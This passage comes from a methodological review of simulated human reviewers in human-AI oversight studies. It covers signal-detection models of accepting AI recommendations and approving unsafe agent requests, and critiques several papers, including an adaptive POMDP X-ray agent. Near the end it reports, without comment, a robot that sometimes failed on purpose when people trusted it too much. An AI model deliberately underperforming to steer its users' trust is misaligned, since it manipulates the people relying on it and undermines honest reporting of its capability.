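average hit rate = Φ[(μ_d/2 − μ_c) / √(1 + σ_d²/4 + σ_c² − ρσ_dσ_c)]

average false-alarm rate = Φ[(−μ_d/2 − μ_c) / √(1 + σ_d²/4 + σ_c² + ρσ_dσ_c)]

Differences between people make the square roots larger, which pulls both averages towards 50%. If everyone has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0, the hit rate is 69%. If d′ and c vary around those values with a standard deviation of 0.75 each, and are uncorrelated, the average hit rate falls to 65%. So a simulated population with too much spread will seem worse at reviewing than the real one.

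### Three ways to draw people

The easiest way to build the population is to turn each participant's estimates into a simulated reviewer, so a study with 118 people yields 118 reviewers, or more if the program copies them. This requires no assumption about how traits are distributed in the population, and it keeps the combinations of traits found in real people. But it also keeps the random error in every estimate.

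A hierarchical model separates the two. In its lower level, each person's hits and false alarms depend on their own d′ and c. The upper level describes the population those values come from, including their means, spreads and correlation. The software estimates both levels at once, and each simulated reviewer is a new draw from the upper level. *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* explains that hierarchical models are useful because fitting each person separately gives noisy estimates, while fitting a single set of parameters to the whole group ignores how people differ. The method suits studies with many participants and few decisions from each. *Assessing cognitive dysfunction in Parkinson's disease* used hierarchical signal detection for an online test of this kind.

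It is also possible to draw each parameter separately, from its own distribution. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, fitted a hierarchical model of this form to 131 people who sorted images with and without advice from a mock AI. Each person's d′ came from one bell curve and their c from another, with no correlation between the two. (Here d′ measures how well people sorted the images, not how well they told good advice from bad.)

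Leaving out the correlation between d′ and c can understate how many reviewers accept most incorrect outputs. In an invented population with a mean d′ of 1, a mean c of −0.3, standard deviations of 0.5 and a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the least able reviewers tend to be the most lenient, and about 6.3% of all reviewers would accept more than 80% of incorrect outputs. Drawing d′ and c independently from the same two normal distributions lowers that share to 3.1%. The average false-alarm rate is 43% either way, so it would not reveal the difference.

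A reviewer's parameters under different designs should also be drawn together. Someone who is lenient with a plain prompt is probably still rather lenient with a disclaimer. If the program draws the two criteria separately, a simulated reviewer's leniency under one design is unrelated to their leniency under the other, and an adaptive agent cannot use what it learned about the reviewer in one block in the next.

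Peters and Scharlau's results show roughly how much real people vary. The average d′ was 0.95 without advice (standard deviation 0.83), 2.46 with correct advice (1.09), and 0.28 with incorrect advice (1.56). Some people almost ignored the incorrect advice, and others followed it so closely that they did far worse than guessing. Each person judged 216 images per session, so random error accounts for little of the 0.83. Part of it comes from combining results for sorting geometric shapes with results for a quite different task, telling real photos from fake ones.

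### Why raw estimates look too varied

An estimate is a true value plus random error. Across a group of people, therefore,

variance of estimates = variance of true values + average squared standard error

In another invented population, true d′ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Everyone judges 20 correct and 20 incorrect outputs, which gives each estimate of d′ a standard error of about 0.41. The estimates will then have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.17) = 0.65, which is 30% too large.

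A hierarchical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group mean. The weight it puts on the person's own data is

w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

where σ is the true spread and s the standard error. In this example w is 0.59, so someone with a raw estimate of 2 ends up at 1.59. The pull makes estimates more accurate on average. Rouder and Mehrvarz (2026), in *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition*, show this with 200 synthetic people who each contribute ten response times. The plain averages missed people's true speeds by 71 milliseconds, and the hierarchical estimates missed by 60.

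These better estimates still make a bad simulated population, because as a group they are too similar. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) found both problems in the same data: the raw estimates were the most spread out, and the hierarchical ones were not spread out enough. The solution is to draw new people from the fitted population, whose standard deviation is the model's estimate of σ itself. In the invented example, if the model estimates σ correctly, the options look like this:

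| Simulated reviewers built from | Standard deviation of d′ | Share who do worse than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 0.65 | 6.2% |
| Estimates pulled towards the mean | 0.38 | 0.5% |
| New draws from the fitted population | 0.50 | 2.3% |
| (True population) | 0.50 | 2.3% |

Excess spread is especially misleading when a designer tests an adaptive agent. Even if three features have no effect on anybody, random error gives each participant a different d′ estimate for each feature. If a program treats these estimates as real, every simulated reviewer has a "best" feature, and an agent that finds it will seem to raise d′ by about 0.35 on average. (The largest of three independent errors averages 0.85 standard errors.) The false gain is larger with fewer outputs per feature.

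Hierarchical models can err in the opposite direction, by underestimating the spread of the population. A commentary on Aylward and colleagues' *Altered learning under uncertainty in unmedicated mood and anxiety disorders* argues that pulling individual estimates very strongly toward the group average can be a sign of this error. It tends to happen when the data contain little information about the spread, for example because several combinations of parameters explain the choices equally well. The simulated reviewers would then be too alike, and the designer would be too confident that one screen suits everyone.

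### Individuals, types or one average person

Some researchers sort people into a few types instead of giving each person their own parameters. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tested this with 51 participants who supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants controlled how widely the robots spread out, and reported each rise or fall in their trust. The model predicts the next level of trust from the current one and the robots' recent performance:

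next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + constant

Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far. A, B and the constant can each take different values for positive and negative performance, so trust can fall faster than it rises. The researchers fitted the model to each person, to everyone together, and to each of three clusters of people with similar values of A. They called the clusters ambivalent (59% of people), pessimistic (33%) and optimistic (8%). These percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so two participants seem to be missing.

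Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first session and tested them on the second. They compared the models by their largest error for any one person. The single model for everyone did worst. Two of the three cluster models, the pessimistic and optimistic ones, did better than the individual models. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, since a model fitted to one person's single session also fits the random variation in that session.

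The comparison with the individual models isn't fair, however, because the largest error among four optimists will usually be smaller than the largest among about 50 people, even if both models are equally good. The ambivalent cluster, which contains most of the participants, did not beat the individual models. The study gives decent evidence that three types describe people better than one average person does, but much weaker evidence that types are better than individual estimates.

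To build a population from these types, one would pick a cluster for each simulated person with probability equal to its share, then give the person that cluster's parameters. Optimists were 4 of the 49 people, so their true share could be from about 3% to 19%. The researchers used k-means clustering, which returns as many clusters as requested even if people vary smoothly. They chose three because larger numbers produced clusters of a single person.

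The pessimistic cluster also has a negative B, so a simulated pessimist loses trust when the robots do better than before and gains some when they do worse. That is hard to believe of a third of the population, and it is worth finding out why B is negative before simulating from these clusters.

### What more simulated people cannot add

Every simulation result has two kinds of uncertainty. Xie (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, calls them simulation uncertainty, which shrinks with longer runs, and input uncertainty, which shrinks only with more real-world data. Because longer runs are easy to do, they can reduce simulation uncertainty almost to zero, and it is then easy to forget the input uncertainty that remains.

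In the raw counts from the approval study by Hossain's team, the rate of unsafe approvals was 8.3 percentage points lower with the rearranged screen than with the chronological log. If someone builds simulated reviewers with exactly these two rates and runs a million unsafe requests on each screen, the simulated gap will have a 95% interval of about 8.2 to 8.5 points, but the interval from the volunteers was wide enough to include no difference.

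To carry the uncertainty through, one puts the whole algorithm inside another loop:

1. Draw one plausible set of population values (the means, spreads and correlations) from the fitted hierarchical model. Without such a model, pick a new sample of participants at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and fit again.
2. Build a simulated population from these values, run all the designs and record the differences between them.
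3. Repeat perhaps a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The random sampling must select whole people rather than single decisions, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. For slow simulations, Xie replaces the program with a fast approximation. The same method estimates how much of the total uncertainty comes from the input, so the designer can judge whether a longer run would help.

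This loop doesn't account for a wrong choice of model. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) points out that if the chosen family of distributions cannot fit the real one, the error remains however much data one collects. For example, a bell curve for the criterion cannot represent a separate group of people who approve everything unread. If one reviewer in ten does that, the fitted curve will widen, shift towards leniency and misdescribe both groups.

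*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) calculates how many survey answers simulated by a language model one can use before the resulting intervals become too narrow to be trusted. That number is roughly inversely proportional to the mismatch between the simulated and human answers.

### Where the parameters came from

*When to Trust the Machine* (Hani, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) simulated 24,000 people who each made 1,000 decisions with a driving assistant. The assistant was right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time and gave one of four levels of explanation, from none to a full account of its confidence, reasons and uncertainty. With full explanations, the average gap between a simulated person's trust and the assistant's true reliability fell from 0.454 to 0.261. The paper concludes that transparency explains 73% of the variation in this gap.

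None of the 24,000 comes from a fitted person. Starting trust was spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. The learning rate averaged 0.10 after good outcomes and 0.30 after bad ones, and risk tolerance centred on 0.5. These values are choices guided by earlier findings that people lose trust faster than they gain it. The paper then lists faster loss of trust after errors as confirmation that the simulation is realistic, although the learning rates guarantee it. The method section also doesn't derive the main result, the effect of explanations, from human data. The 73% depends on how strong the program makes that effect and how much it makes the simulated people differ, so it isn't evidence about real drivers.

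Some of the results are also inconsistent. The three reliability levels average 73%, so about 733 of every 1,000 recommendations are correct. Simulated people without explanations followed only 176 of every 1,000, so they must have rejected at least 557 correct ones. Yet the paper, which defines undertrust errors as rejections of correct recommendations, reports only 16.3 per 1,000 decisions. Either it doesn't count these errors the way it defines them, or there is a mistake somewhere. Hani and colleagues do call for experiments with people to validate the findings and refine the parameters.

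In *PA-User*, Zerhoudi (2026) is more open about what the simulation can support. PA-User simulates people reading search results that may come from humans or AI. The simulated user accepts, checks or discards each result. Checking uses a limited budget of effort, which recovers between sessions. The user also keeps a running estimate of how reliable each kind of source is, as in the Beta model of trust.

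Zerhoudi took the parameters from surveys and benchmarks. Medical questions have stakes of 0.95 and casual ones 0.20, and a user who checks a result judges its accuracy correctly 80% of the time. The 200 simulated users saw 50 lists of ten results each. They checked 34.5% of the results, compared with 70.2% when effort was unlimited. In medicine and finance, checking reduced the rate of regretted decisions from 17.1% to 12.2%.

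Some of these numbers follow almost directly from the inputs. A simulated user who always accepts has a regret rate of 17.6% in medicine. Zerhoudi assumed that 6% of human and 29% of AI medical answers are wrong, and lists contained equal shares of both, so on average 17.5% of the listed answers would be wrong. Other results depend on assumptions that might easily be different. If checking were right only 60% of the time and users checked just as often, the regret rate in medicine and finance would be about 13.4% instead of 12.2%. That difference is roughly four times the variation between three runs with different random numbers, which was at most 0.3 percentage points.

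The 200 users also share most of their parameters and differ mainly in the topics they look up, so they hardly form a population in the sense needed here. Zerhoudi names the lack of real user data as the main limitation and does not claim to predict real users. PA-User can still show what each mechanism contributes, by switching the mechanisms off one at a time. This is a legitimate use of assumed reviewers that requires no fitted parameters.

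### Eighty volunteers with twelve decisions each

The approval study by Hossain and colleagues did record real decisions, 12 from each of the 20 volunteers per screen, so it should be a better starting point. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement. The pooled approvals give these estimates of d′ and c, next to two of the study's other measures:

| Screen | d′ | c | Comprehension | Median decision time |
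|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.26 | −0.75 | 57% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 1.45 | −0.56 | 68% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 1.60 | −0.35 | 77% | 38.6 s |
| Rearranged screen | 1.77 | −0.19 | 82% | 33.2 s |

Each step adds some sensitivity and takes away some leniency. Volunteers also found the log and the rearranged screen much more demanding than the plain prompt. From the plain prompt to the rearranged screen, c rises by 0.57, with a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.84. d′ rises by 0.52, but its interval, −0.02 to 1.06, includes zero. The rearranged screen clearly made people stricter and probably made them better at telling good requests from bad. These intervals are too narrow because they treat all decisions as independent. Hossain and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory because they did not preregister them.

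The study therefore supports a rough simulation of how an average reviewer responds to each screen, but not of how reviewers differ. With six harmless requests per reviewer, a hit rate can take only seven values, and someone who would approve 92% of harmless requests in the long run has a 59% chance of approving all six. More than half of the volunteers with the plain prompt would be expected to have a hit rate of exactly 0 or 1.

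Suppose twenty reviewers all have the d′ of 1.26 and the c of −0.75 estimated for the plain prompt. If each judges six harmless and six unsafe requests, their estimated d′ values, after the usual half-acceptance correction, will average 1.03 with a standard deviation of 0.64. Typically the worst reviewer will appear no better than guessing, and the best will score at least 1.8. About three of the twenty will approve at least five of the six unsafe requests. A designer might mistake this chance variation for a real difference and conclude that 16% of reviewers are dangerously careless.

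Subtracting the expected error doesn't help much with so few people. If the true standard deviation of d′ were 0.5 (an invented number), the estimate from twenty volunteers could be anywhere between zero and about 0.8. Combining all four screens would narrow that range if people differ by the same amount on each. The study's statistical model allowed volunteers to differ, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

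The consequences depend on what the designer wants to know. The next table shows three simulated populations with invented spreads and no correlation between d′ and c. All three exactly reproduce the study's approval rates because the means of d′ and c compensate for the spread.

| Invented standard deviation of d′ and of c | Unsafe requests approved, plain prompt / rearranged | Reviewers who approve over 80% of unsafe requests, plain prompt / rearranged |
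|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% / 24% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.5 | 55% / 24% | 11% / 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 55% / 24% | 21% / 2% |

Any of these rows will do for a company that cares about the average. But a company worried that one careless employee will approve a ruinous transfer needs the last column, and researchers can't tell from the study which row is right. To find out, they would need to fit a hierarchical model to decisions from many more volunteers, or to many more decisions from each.

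Each volunteer saw only one screen, so nobody knows whether volunteers who are lenient with the plain prompt are also lenient with the log. Testing an agent that switches between screens on these simulated reviewers would therefore require making up that correlation. The results also varied with the type of request. When the breach depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the rearranged screen. Simulated reviewers with a single d′ and c per screen would approve fewer of these requests with the rearranged screen than with the log, because the same d′ and c apply to every type of request, including those the rearranged screen doesn't help with.

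## Agent features tested on simulated X-ray reviewers

Each participant in the X-ray experiment by Herse and colleagues made 60 decisions and, unlike the volunteers in the approval study, used all three versions of the agent. The team built a simulated reviewer for each participant and used these reviewers to test an agent that chooses its features to suit the person. The simulated reviewers gave more correct answers with this agent than with one that had no added features or one that picked features at random. But the simulation, as the paper describes it, exaggerates how strongly people respond to a feature, so the size of the gain doesn't reliably predict how real reviewers would perform.

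### Sixty decisions per person

The task was to decide whether a chest X-ray showed viral pneumonia. To choose the images, the team first had 48 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, judge 64 X-rays without help. People did significantly better than chance on 36 of them, worse than chance on six, and about as well as chance on the other 22. The team took ten of the 36 as "easy" images and ten of the 22 as "hard" ones. Half of each set showed pneumonia.

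For the main experiment they recruited 153 people, who received $3 for a session of 25 to 30 minutes. A two-minute video introduced the agent as a Pepper robot called Assisto. After that it appeared only in still pictures with text. Each trial went like this:

1. The participant looked at an X-ray for four seconds and answered whether it showed pneumonia.
2. The agent displayed one of three messages. With no added feature, it announced that it had made a recommendation. The disclaimer warned that the sample had qualities that might affect the system. The request for more information asked the participant to tick what they had noticed in the X-ray, such as white spots or clouding.
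3. The agent gave its recommendation, and the participant answered the original question again.

The boxes participants ticked did not change the recommendation, and the disclaimer appeared once with every X-ray, so neither feature helped participants identify the wrong recommendations.

Each X-ray appeared three times, once with each message, in an order that varied between participants. The agent was right 60% of the time with each feature. Participants didn't know this and never found out whether their own answers were correct.

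The team excluded 35 people for not taking the task seriously, apparently because nearly all their answers were the same, which left 118. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how a disclaimer affects people who read it. But it removes almost a quarter of the sample, and a designer worried about reviewers clicking the same button all day would want some of those people in the simulated population.

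Answers changed on 26% of X-rays with no added feature, 23% with the disclaimer and 22% with the request, or about 5.2, 4.6 and 4.4 of the 20 X-rays per feature. Both features differed significantly from no feature but not from each other. Difficulty mattered about as much, with answers changing on 23% of easy X-rays and 26% of hard ones. In the original report of the experiment, Herse, Vitale and Williams add that the size and direction of a feature's influence depended on the task's difficulty.

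The choice of which X-rays the agent got wrong could have skewed these averages. The team made this choice in advance, at random and separately for each feature, and every participant saw the same mistakes, so a larger sample would not fix the problem. With eight mistakes per feature, those shown with the disclaimer could easily have been more obvious than those shown without it, and the disclaimer would then seem to help people reject bad advice. Drawing a new set of mistakes for each participant would have averaged this out.

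### From 118 people to 118 simulated reviewers

A participant's final answer counted as a hit or a false alarm when it matched the agent's, even if the participant had held that answer from the start.

The team estimated a separate d′ and c for each person in each of six conditions (three features at two levels of difficulty), or 12 parameters from 60 decisions. Each condition has only about six correct and four incorrect recommendations, too few to measure one person's d′ with any precision. Hit or false-alarm rates of exactly 0 or 1 must have been common, but the paper doesn't mention any correction for them.

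To simulate a decision, the program draws a random number ψ from a standard bell curve to represent how convincing this combination of X-ray and recommendation is. As usual in signal detection, it shifts ψ by half of d′ (up for a correct recommendation, down for an incorrect one) and compares the result with c. It uses the person's own d′ and c for the current feature and difficulty. Herse and colleagues kept only values of ψ between −j and +j, because they reasoned that the 20 X-rays in the experiment covered only part of all possible X-rays, so the simulated ones should too. Within that range, they labelled the most misleading share ρ as hard, which meant the lowest values for correct recommendations and the highest for incorrect ones.

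They chose j and ρ by grid search, trying every combination of ten values of j, from 0.1 to 1, and nine values of ρ, from 0.1 to 0.9. For each of the 90 combinations, the simulated reviewers judged a set of X-rays without an added feature. The program estimated d′ and c from their decisions and compared these estimates with the values from the real participants. The best match was j = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2. Correct recommendations therefore counted as hard if ψ fell between −0.4 and −0.24, and incorrect ones if it fell between 0.24 and 0.4.

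### The adaptive agent

A Markov decision process is a standard way to describe a series of choices. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The agent receives a reward and looks for the actions that bring the most reward over time. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't see the state but gets an observation that gives a clue to it. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state.

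| Part of the POMDP | In the X-ray simulation |
|---|---|
| State | The reviewer's trust: low, moderate or high |
| Action | No feature, the disclaimer or the request for more information |
| Observation | The reviewer's criterion c, sorted into five levels between −2.32 and 2.32 |
| Reward | A score from −3 to +3 for the change in accuracy since the last batch |

After each action the agent updates its probabilities in two stages. It first works out where trust has probably moved, then adjusts for what it observed:

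new probability of a state ∝ P(observation | state, action) × Σ P(state | old state, action) × old probability

In an example with invented numbers, the agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to low trust, 0.5 to moderate trust and 0.3 to high trust. It shows a disclaimer, which it predicts will lower trust somewhat, and the probabilities become 0.35, 0.47 and 0.18. The reviewer's c is then fairly high, between 0.46 and 1.39, which means the reviewer accepts reluctantly. If such a c occurs 50% of the time when trust is low, 20% when it is moderate and 10% when it is high, the probabilities become 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06. The agent now looks for the feature that would bring the most reward from someone who probably doesn't trust it much. If leaving out the disclaimer has worked well with such people, the agent will probably leave it out.

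The aim is accuracy rather than maximum trust. Herse and colleagues assume that each person has a best criterion and that adding or removing agent features can move them towards it.

The agent needs starting values for all these probabilities. The team got them from the human data, using a regression between c and the trust questionnaire that participants had filled in before the task. They fitted the regression only to trials without an added feature, then used it for the disclaimer and the request as well. They acknowledge that this may give inaccurate starting values, and reply that the agent corrects them as it goes along. (Whether c measures trust at all is a separate matter.)

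The team split the 118 people into ten groups so that the agent wouldn't be tested on the same people who supplied its starting values. They estimated the values from nine groups, tested the agent on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't test the simulation against new human behaviour, because the simulated people in the test group still behave according to parameters estimated from their own data.

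Each simulated reviewer went through 100 rounds, which the paper calls epochs, with one feature per round. Each round had ten test X-rays, which counted towards the results, and ten training X-rays, for which the agent knew the right answer. The agent used the training X-rays to estimate c, calculate its reward and pick the next feature, looking only one step ahead. A hospital using such an agent would need a steady supply of cases with known diagnoses, one for every real case.

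The agent gave correct recommendations on 60% of the test X-rays but 50% of the training ones. The team chose the 50% rate to avoid bias in the estimate of c, so the agent learned under slightly different conditions from those in the test. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1, the best criterion is 0 when half the recommendations are correct and about −0.4 when 60% are. Under ordinary signal detection, using a criterion of 0 when 60% are correct would lower accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points.

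### Adaptive, plain and random

The plain agent never added a feature, and the random one picked one of the three options each round, in the same sequence for every reviewer. All three agents presented the same X-rays. At the end, the simulated reviewers had these accuracies:

| Agent | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 63% | 17 points |
| No added feature | 58% | 19 points |
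| Random features | 55% | 16 points |

The adaptive agent beat the plain one by 5 points (95% interval 2 to 8) and the random one by 8 points (6 to 10). The plain agent beat the random one by 3 points (1 to 6). Herse and colleagues conclude that features help if an agent chooses them well for each person, and that adding them without thought can be worse than leaving them out.

The agent's recommendations were right about 60% of the time, so a reviewer who accepted all of them would have been right equally often. Only reviewers with the adaptive agent did better than this, by about 3 points. Reviewers with the plain agent did slightly worse than if they had accepted every recommendation.

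The paper also compares the agents round by round, and the results look much stronger. The adaptive agent beats the plain one with a t value of 32.89 when the 100 rounds are the sample, and 35.15 when the measure is cumulative accuracy. These values are so large mainly because each round averages over all the simulated reviewers, and the program could just as easily have run 1,000 rounds. Cumulative accuracy also includes nearly all the same decisions from one round to the next, so the rounds are not independent. The comparison across the 118 reviewers is the better test, although even it treats their parameters as if they were known exactly.

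The team's other conclusion, that features added without thought do harm, follows from the averages. The random agent used each option about a third of the time. If its average was 55% and the plain option gives 58%, the disclaimer and the request must average between 53% and 54%. So for the simulated reviewers as a group, the two features lowered accuracy by 4 or 5 points. That is about the effect of one X-ray out of the original 20, so it matters that the agent's mistakes fell on different X-rays with different features.

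### Very little room for chance

The restriction on ψ has a much larger effect on the results than its place in the paper suggests. (The paper contains none of the calculations that follow.)

If ψ can have any value, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0.1 accepts 66% of correct recommendations and 27% of incorrect ones. With an agent that is right 60% of the time, this reviewer gives the right answer 68% of the time. If ψ is restricted to between −0.4 and 0.4, the evidence for a correct recommendation is at least −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, which is just enough to accept. The evidence for an incorrect one is at most 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is too little to accept, so the reviewer is right every time.

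The problem is that d′ and c are measured in units of the evidence's standard deviation. The standard deviation of ψ is 1 in the full model but 0.23 when ψ is restricted to ±0.4. If d′ stays the same, the two distributions are in effect more than four times as far apart in the restricted model.

Herse and colleagues say that an X-ray more than one standard deviation from the mean would be unlike those in the experiment, for example because the image was very noisy. But they estimated d′ and c from decisions about the experiment's X-rays, so the estimates already reflect how much the evidence varied among them. Even j = 1, the widest range they considered, reduces the standard deviation to 0.54. Without any restriction, the simulated reviewers would have reproduced each person's hit and false-alarm rates, apart from chance variation, and no search would have been needed.

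The restriction doesn't simply make everyone better. It pushes acceptance rates towards 0% or 100%, and the direction depends on the type of X-ray:

| Recommendation | Simulated reviewer never accepts if the person's rate was at most | Simulated reviewer always accepts if the person's rate was at least |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy X-ray | 34% | 60% |
| Correct, hard X-ray | 59% | 66% |
| Incorrect, easy X-ray | 40% | 66% |
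| Incorrect, hard X-ray | 34% | 41% |

A simulated reviewer rejects every correct recommendation on hard X-rays if the participant it models accepted three out of six, but accepts every one if the participant accepted four. A single click in the human experiment can therefore change how a simulated reviewer behaves in hundreds of trials.

The simulation also counts difficulty twice. Hard X-rays use the person's parameters for hard X-rays, which already reflect the difficulty, and they also come from the misleading end of the range. As a result, someone with modest ability can do far worse than guessing. With a d′ of 0.5 and a c of 0.1 on hard X-rays, a reviewer should be right 59% of the time. In the simulation, they would reject every correct recommendation and accept 31% of the incorrect ones, making them right only 28% of the time.

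This can greatly distort a comparison between features. The earlier reviewer became stricter with a disclaimer, accepting 16 instead of 18 of 20 correct recommendations and 8 instead of 12 of 20 incorrect ones. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, this change raises accuracy from 70% to 72%. If these were rates for easy X-rays, the simulated accuracy would be 69% without the disclaimer and 100% with it. An adaptive agent that discovered this reviewer's preference for disclaimers would appear to raise accuracy by 31 points instead of 2.

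The grid search should have caught this, because it compared the simulated reviewers' parameters with those of the real people. One reason it didn't may be the formula for the mismatch. As the paper prints it, the mismatch for each person is

√[(error in d′, easy + error in d′, hard + error in c, easy + error in c, hard)²]

and the search minimises the average over all participants. The square root of a square is just the absolute value, so the formula adds up the four errors and then drops the sign. If the simulated d′ is 1 too high on easy X-rays and 1 too low on hard ones, and both criteria are right, the mismatch is zero. The usual formula would square each error before adding, and would give 1.41.

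The simulation's errors tend to have opposite signs. In the examples above, reviewers became too good on easy X-rays and too bad on hard ones, a pattern the printed formula doesn't capture. A formula that counted the errors separately would probably have led to a wider range for ψ. The mistake may be only in the printed equation, not in the program, which the team offers on request. The paper reports the best values of j and ρ but not how good the match was, so readers can't check this from the paper.

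The simulation also has a smaller proportion of hard X-rays than the experiment. Half the X-rays in the experiment were hard, but with ρ = 0.2, only about one in five is hard in the simulation. Herse and colleagues list the fixed proportion of difficulty among their limitations, but they describe it as defined by the human experiment, which doesn't match these figures.

Rerunning the simulation without the restriction, and with half the X-rays hard, would take little effort and allow a simple check. Herse and colleagues point out that the random agent reflects the human experiment, because participants also saw the features in random order. The simulated reviewers with that agent should therefore be as accurate as the 118 people were with each feature and difficulty. The simulation paper doesn't include this comparison, and the grid search used only the trials without an added feature.

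### Where the gain comes from

If the two added features lower accuracy on average, the agent that adds them must get its 5-point lead over the plain agent by giving each feature to the people it helps. Some of the estimated differences between people are bound to be random error, and the restriction on ψ would enlarge that error.

It is also doubtful that the trust estimate contributes anything. The agent estimates how a reviewer's trust moves from low to moderate or high, but the simulated reviewers have no trust that could change. Their decisions depend only on the current feature, the current difficulty and ψ, not on anything that happened before.

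The observation also becomes less useful over time, because the agent calculates c from all the training decisions so far. After 50 rounds there are 500 decisions, so a new batch of ten changes c very little. Each of the five levels of c is almost a full unit wide, so the observation will usually stay the same from then on, whichever feature the agent shows.

That leaves an agent that learns which feature gives each reviewer the best accuracy. Herse and colleagues similarly say that the agent settles on an individual interface for each participant. A much simpler agent could try each feature for a few rounds and then keep the best one. If it did equally well, the model of trust would be unnecessary, at least in this simulation. The paper does not test this, because it compares the adaptive agent only with agents that learn nothing.

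The reward is also noisy. With ten training X-rays, accuracy can only change in steps of 10 points, so the rewards of +1 and −1 for smaller changes never occur. A rise of exactly 10 points gives a reward of +3, but a fall of exactly 10 points gives −2. Someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of the feature, with each decision independent, would still produce a nonzero reward after 82% of rounds, and the average reward would be slightly positive. The team also set the learning rate to 1, so when the agent is sure of the trust level, each new result replaces the old estimate instead of being averaged with it.

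An agent learning from such noisy rewards would struggle to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points between features, yet this one gained its lead fairly early. Its cumulative accuracy was 4 points ahead of the plain agent's on average over the 100 rounds, and 5 points ahead at the end. This would make sense if the features made a very large difference to some of the simulated reviewers, which is to be expected given the restriction on ψ.

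Real people's responses would also depend on the messages they had already seen. The experiment mixed the three messages, so a participant saw the disclaimer on about one X-ray in three. An adaptive agent that settles on the disclaimer will show it every time. People may stop reading it after the first twenty, but the experiment has no data on this. The simulated reviewers respond to the thousandth disclaimer as they did to the first. They also judge 2,000 X-rays each, which would take a person more than ten hours at roughly the pace of the human sessions.

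Herse and colleagues address this point only for the simulation. They write that fatigue and the order of the features are "not relevant" in a computational experiment, and use this to justify giving every reviewer the same random sequence. That is right for the program, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to know whether the adaptive agent would work on people, because such an agent changes the order and frequency of its features as it learns.

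### What the team left for later

Herse and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three features and kept the agent's accuracy at 60%. They suggest adding other features, including combinations and invented ones, to find the point at which more features stop helping. They also propose running the simulation at every accuracy from 0% to 100% to produce a table for designers. The table would assume that people's d′ and c stay the same as the agent's accuracy changes. That seems unlikely for people who learn how their decisions turned out, though the participants in this experiment never did.

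They also restrict their conclusions to agents that recommend an action and leave it to a person to carry out. If an agent acts by itself unless someone stops it, as an autopilot does, doing nothing counts as relying on it, and the reviewer has to keep watching. An agent that waits for approval before each step is closer to an agent that only recommends, because nothing happens until the reviewer decides.

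The most important item on their list is a test with people, in a laboratory and in ordinary use. The adaptive agent qualifies for one under their own procedure because it was significantly more accurate than both alternatives. Herse's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Optimising Outcomes of Human-Agent Collaboration using Trust Calibration*, presents the agent as the last of four steps, after experiments on how people see an agent, how initial trust predicts results and how features affect decisions. Its abstract mentions no trial of the finished agent on people, and no later trial seems to have been published. The simulation paper by Herse and colleagues has had little follow-up, with four citations in one university's record.

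Such a trial is feasible. Herse and colleagues cite earlier work by Min Chen's team on a robot that also used a POMDP to adapt to a person's trust. The robot handled low-risk objects first to build trust, and sometimes failed on purpose when people trusted it too much. Chen's team tested it in simulation and then in the lab. A trial of the X-ray agent could be fairly small in scope. One group would work with the adaptive agent, one with the plain agent, and one with an agent that tries each feature briefly and keeps the best. The third group would show whether the estimate of trust is worth having.

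## How closely simulated participants have matched real ones

There is no human figure to compare with the five-point gain from Herse's adaptive agent, but other teams have compared simulated participants with real ones on other tasks. Some teams simulated people with a fitted cognitive model, and others used a language model. Simulated participants matched real ones most closely in studies that compared them with the same answers used to build them.

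### Predicting what an AI will answer

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) models how people use explanations to predict an AI's output. Participants see five attributes of a wine, such as acidity and alcohol content, and guess whether the AI will label it Type 1 or Type 2. This is not quite reviewing, because they don't accept or reject anything. Some participants get no explanation. Others see "importance" bars, which show how much each attribute mattered to the AI, or "attribution" bars, which also show which label each attribute counted towards.

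The team first asked 20 students to think aloud while doing the task, and found four strategies:

- watch the same few attributes every time and ignore the explanation;
- look at the attributes with the longest bars, and recall earlier cases with similar values;
- add up the bars for each label;
- match the pattern of bars to earlier patterns and ignore the values themselves, which often misleads.

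CoAX, the resulting model, turns each strategy into a version of instance-based learning. Simulated people decide from remembered cases, and a case counts for more if it is closer to the present one or more recent:

weight of a remembered case = exp(−α × distance) / √(time since it was seen)

The probability of answering "Type 2" is the total weight of the remembered Type 2 cases divided by the total weight of all remembered cases. Cases older than a certain limit drop out.

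Suppose α = 20 and a person remembers two wines. One was Type 2, is 0.05 away from the new wine, and appeared one step ago, so its weight is 0.37. The other was Type 1 and is closer, at 0.02, but it appeared four steps ago, so its weight is 0.67/2 = 0.34. The person says "Type 2" with a probability of 52%, because the more recent wine has slightly more weight than the closer one.

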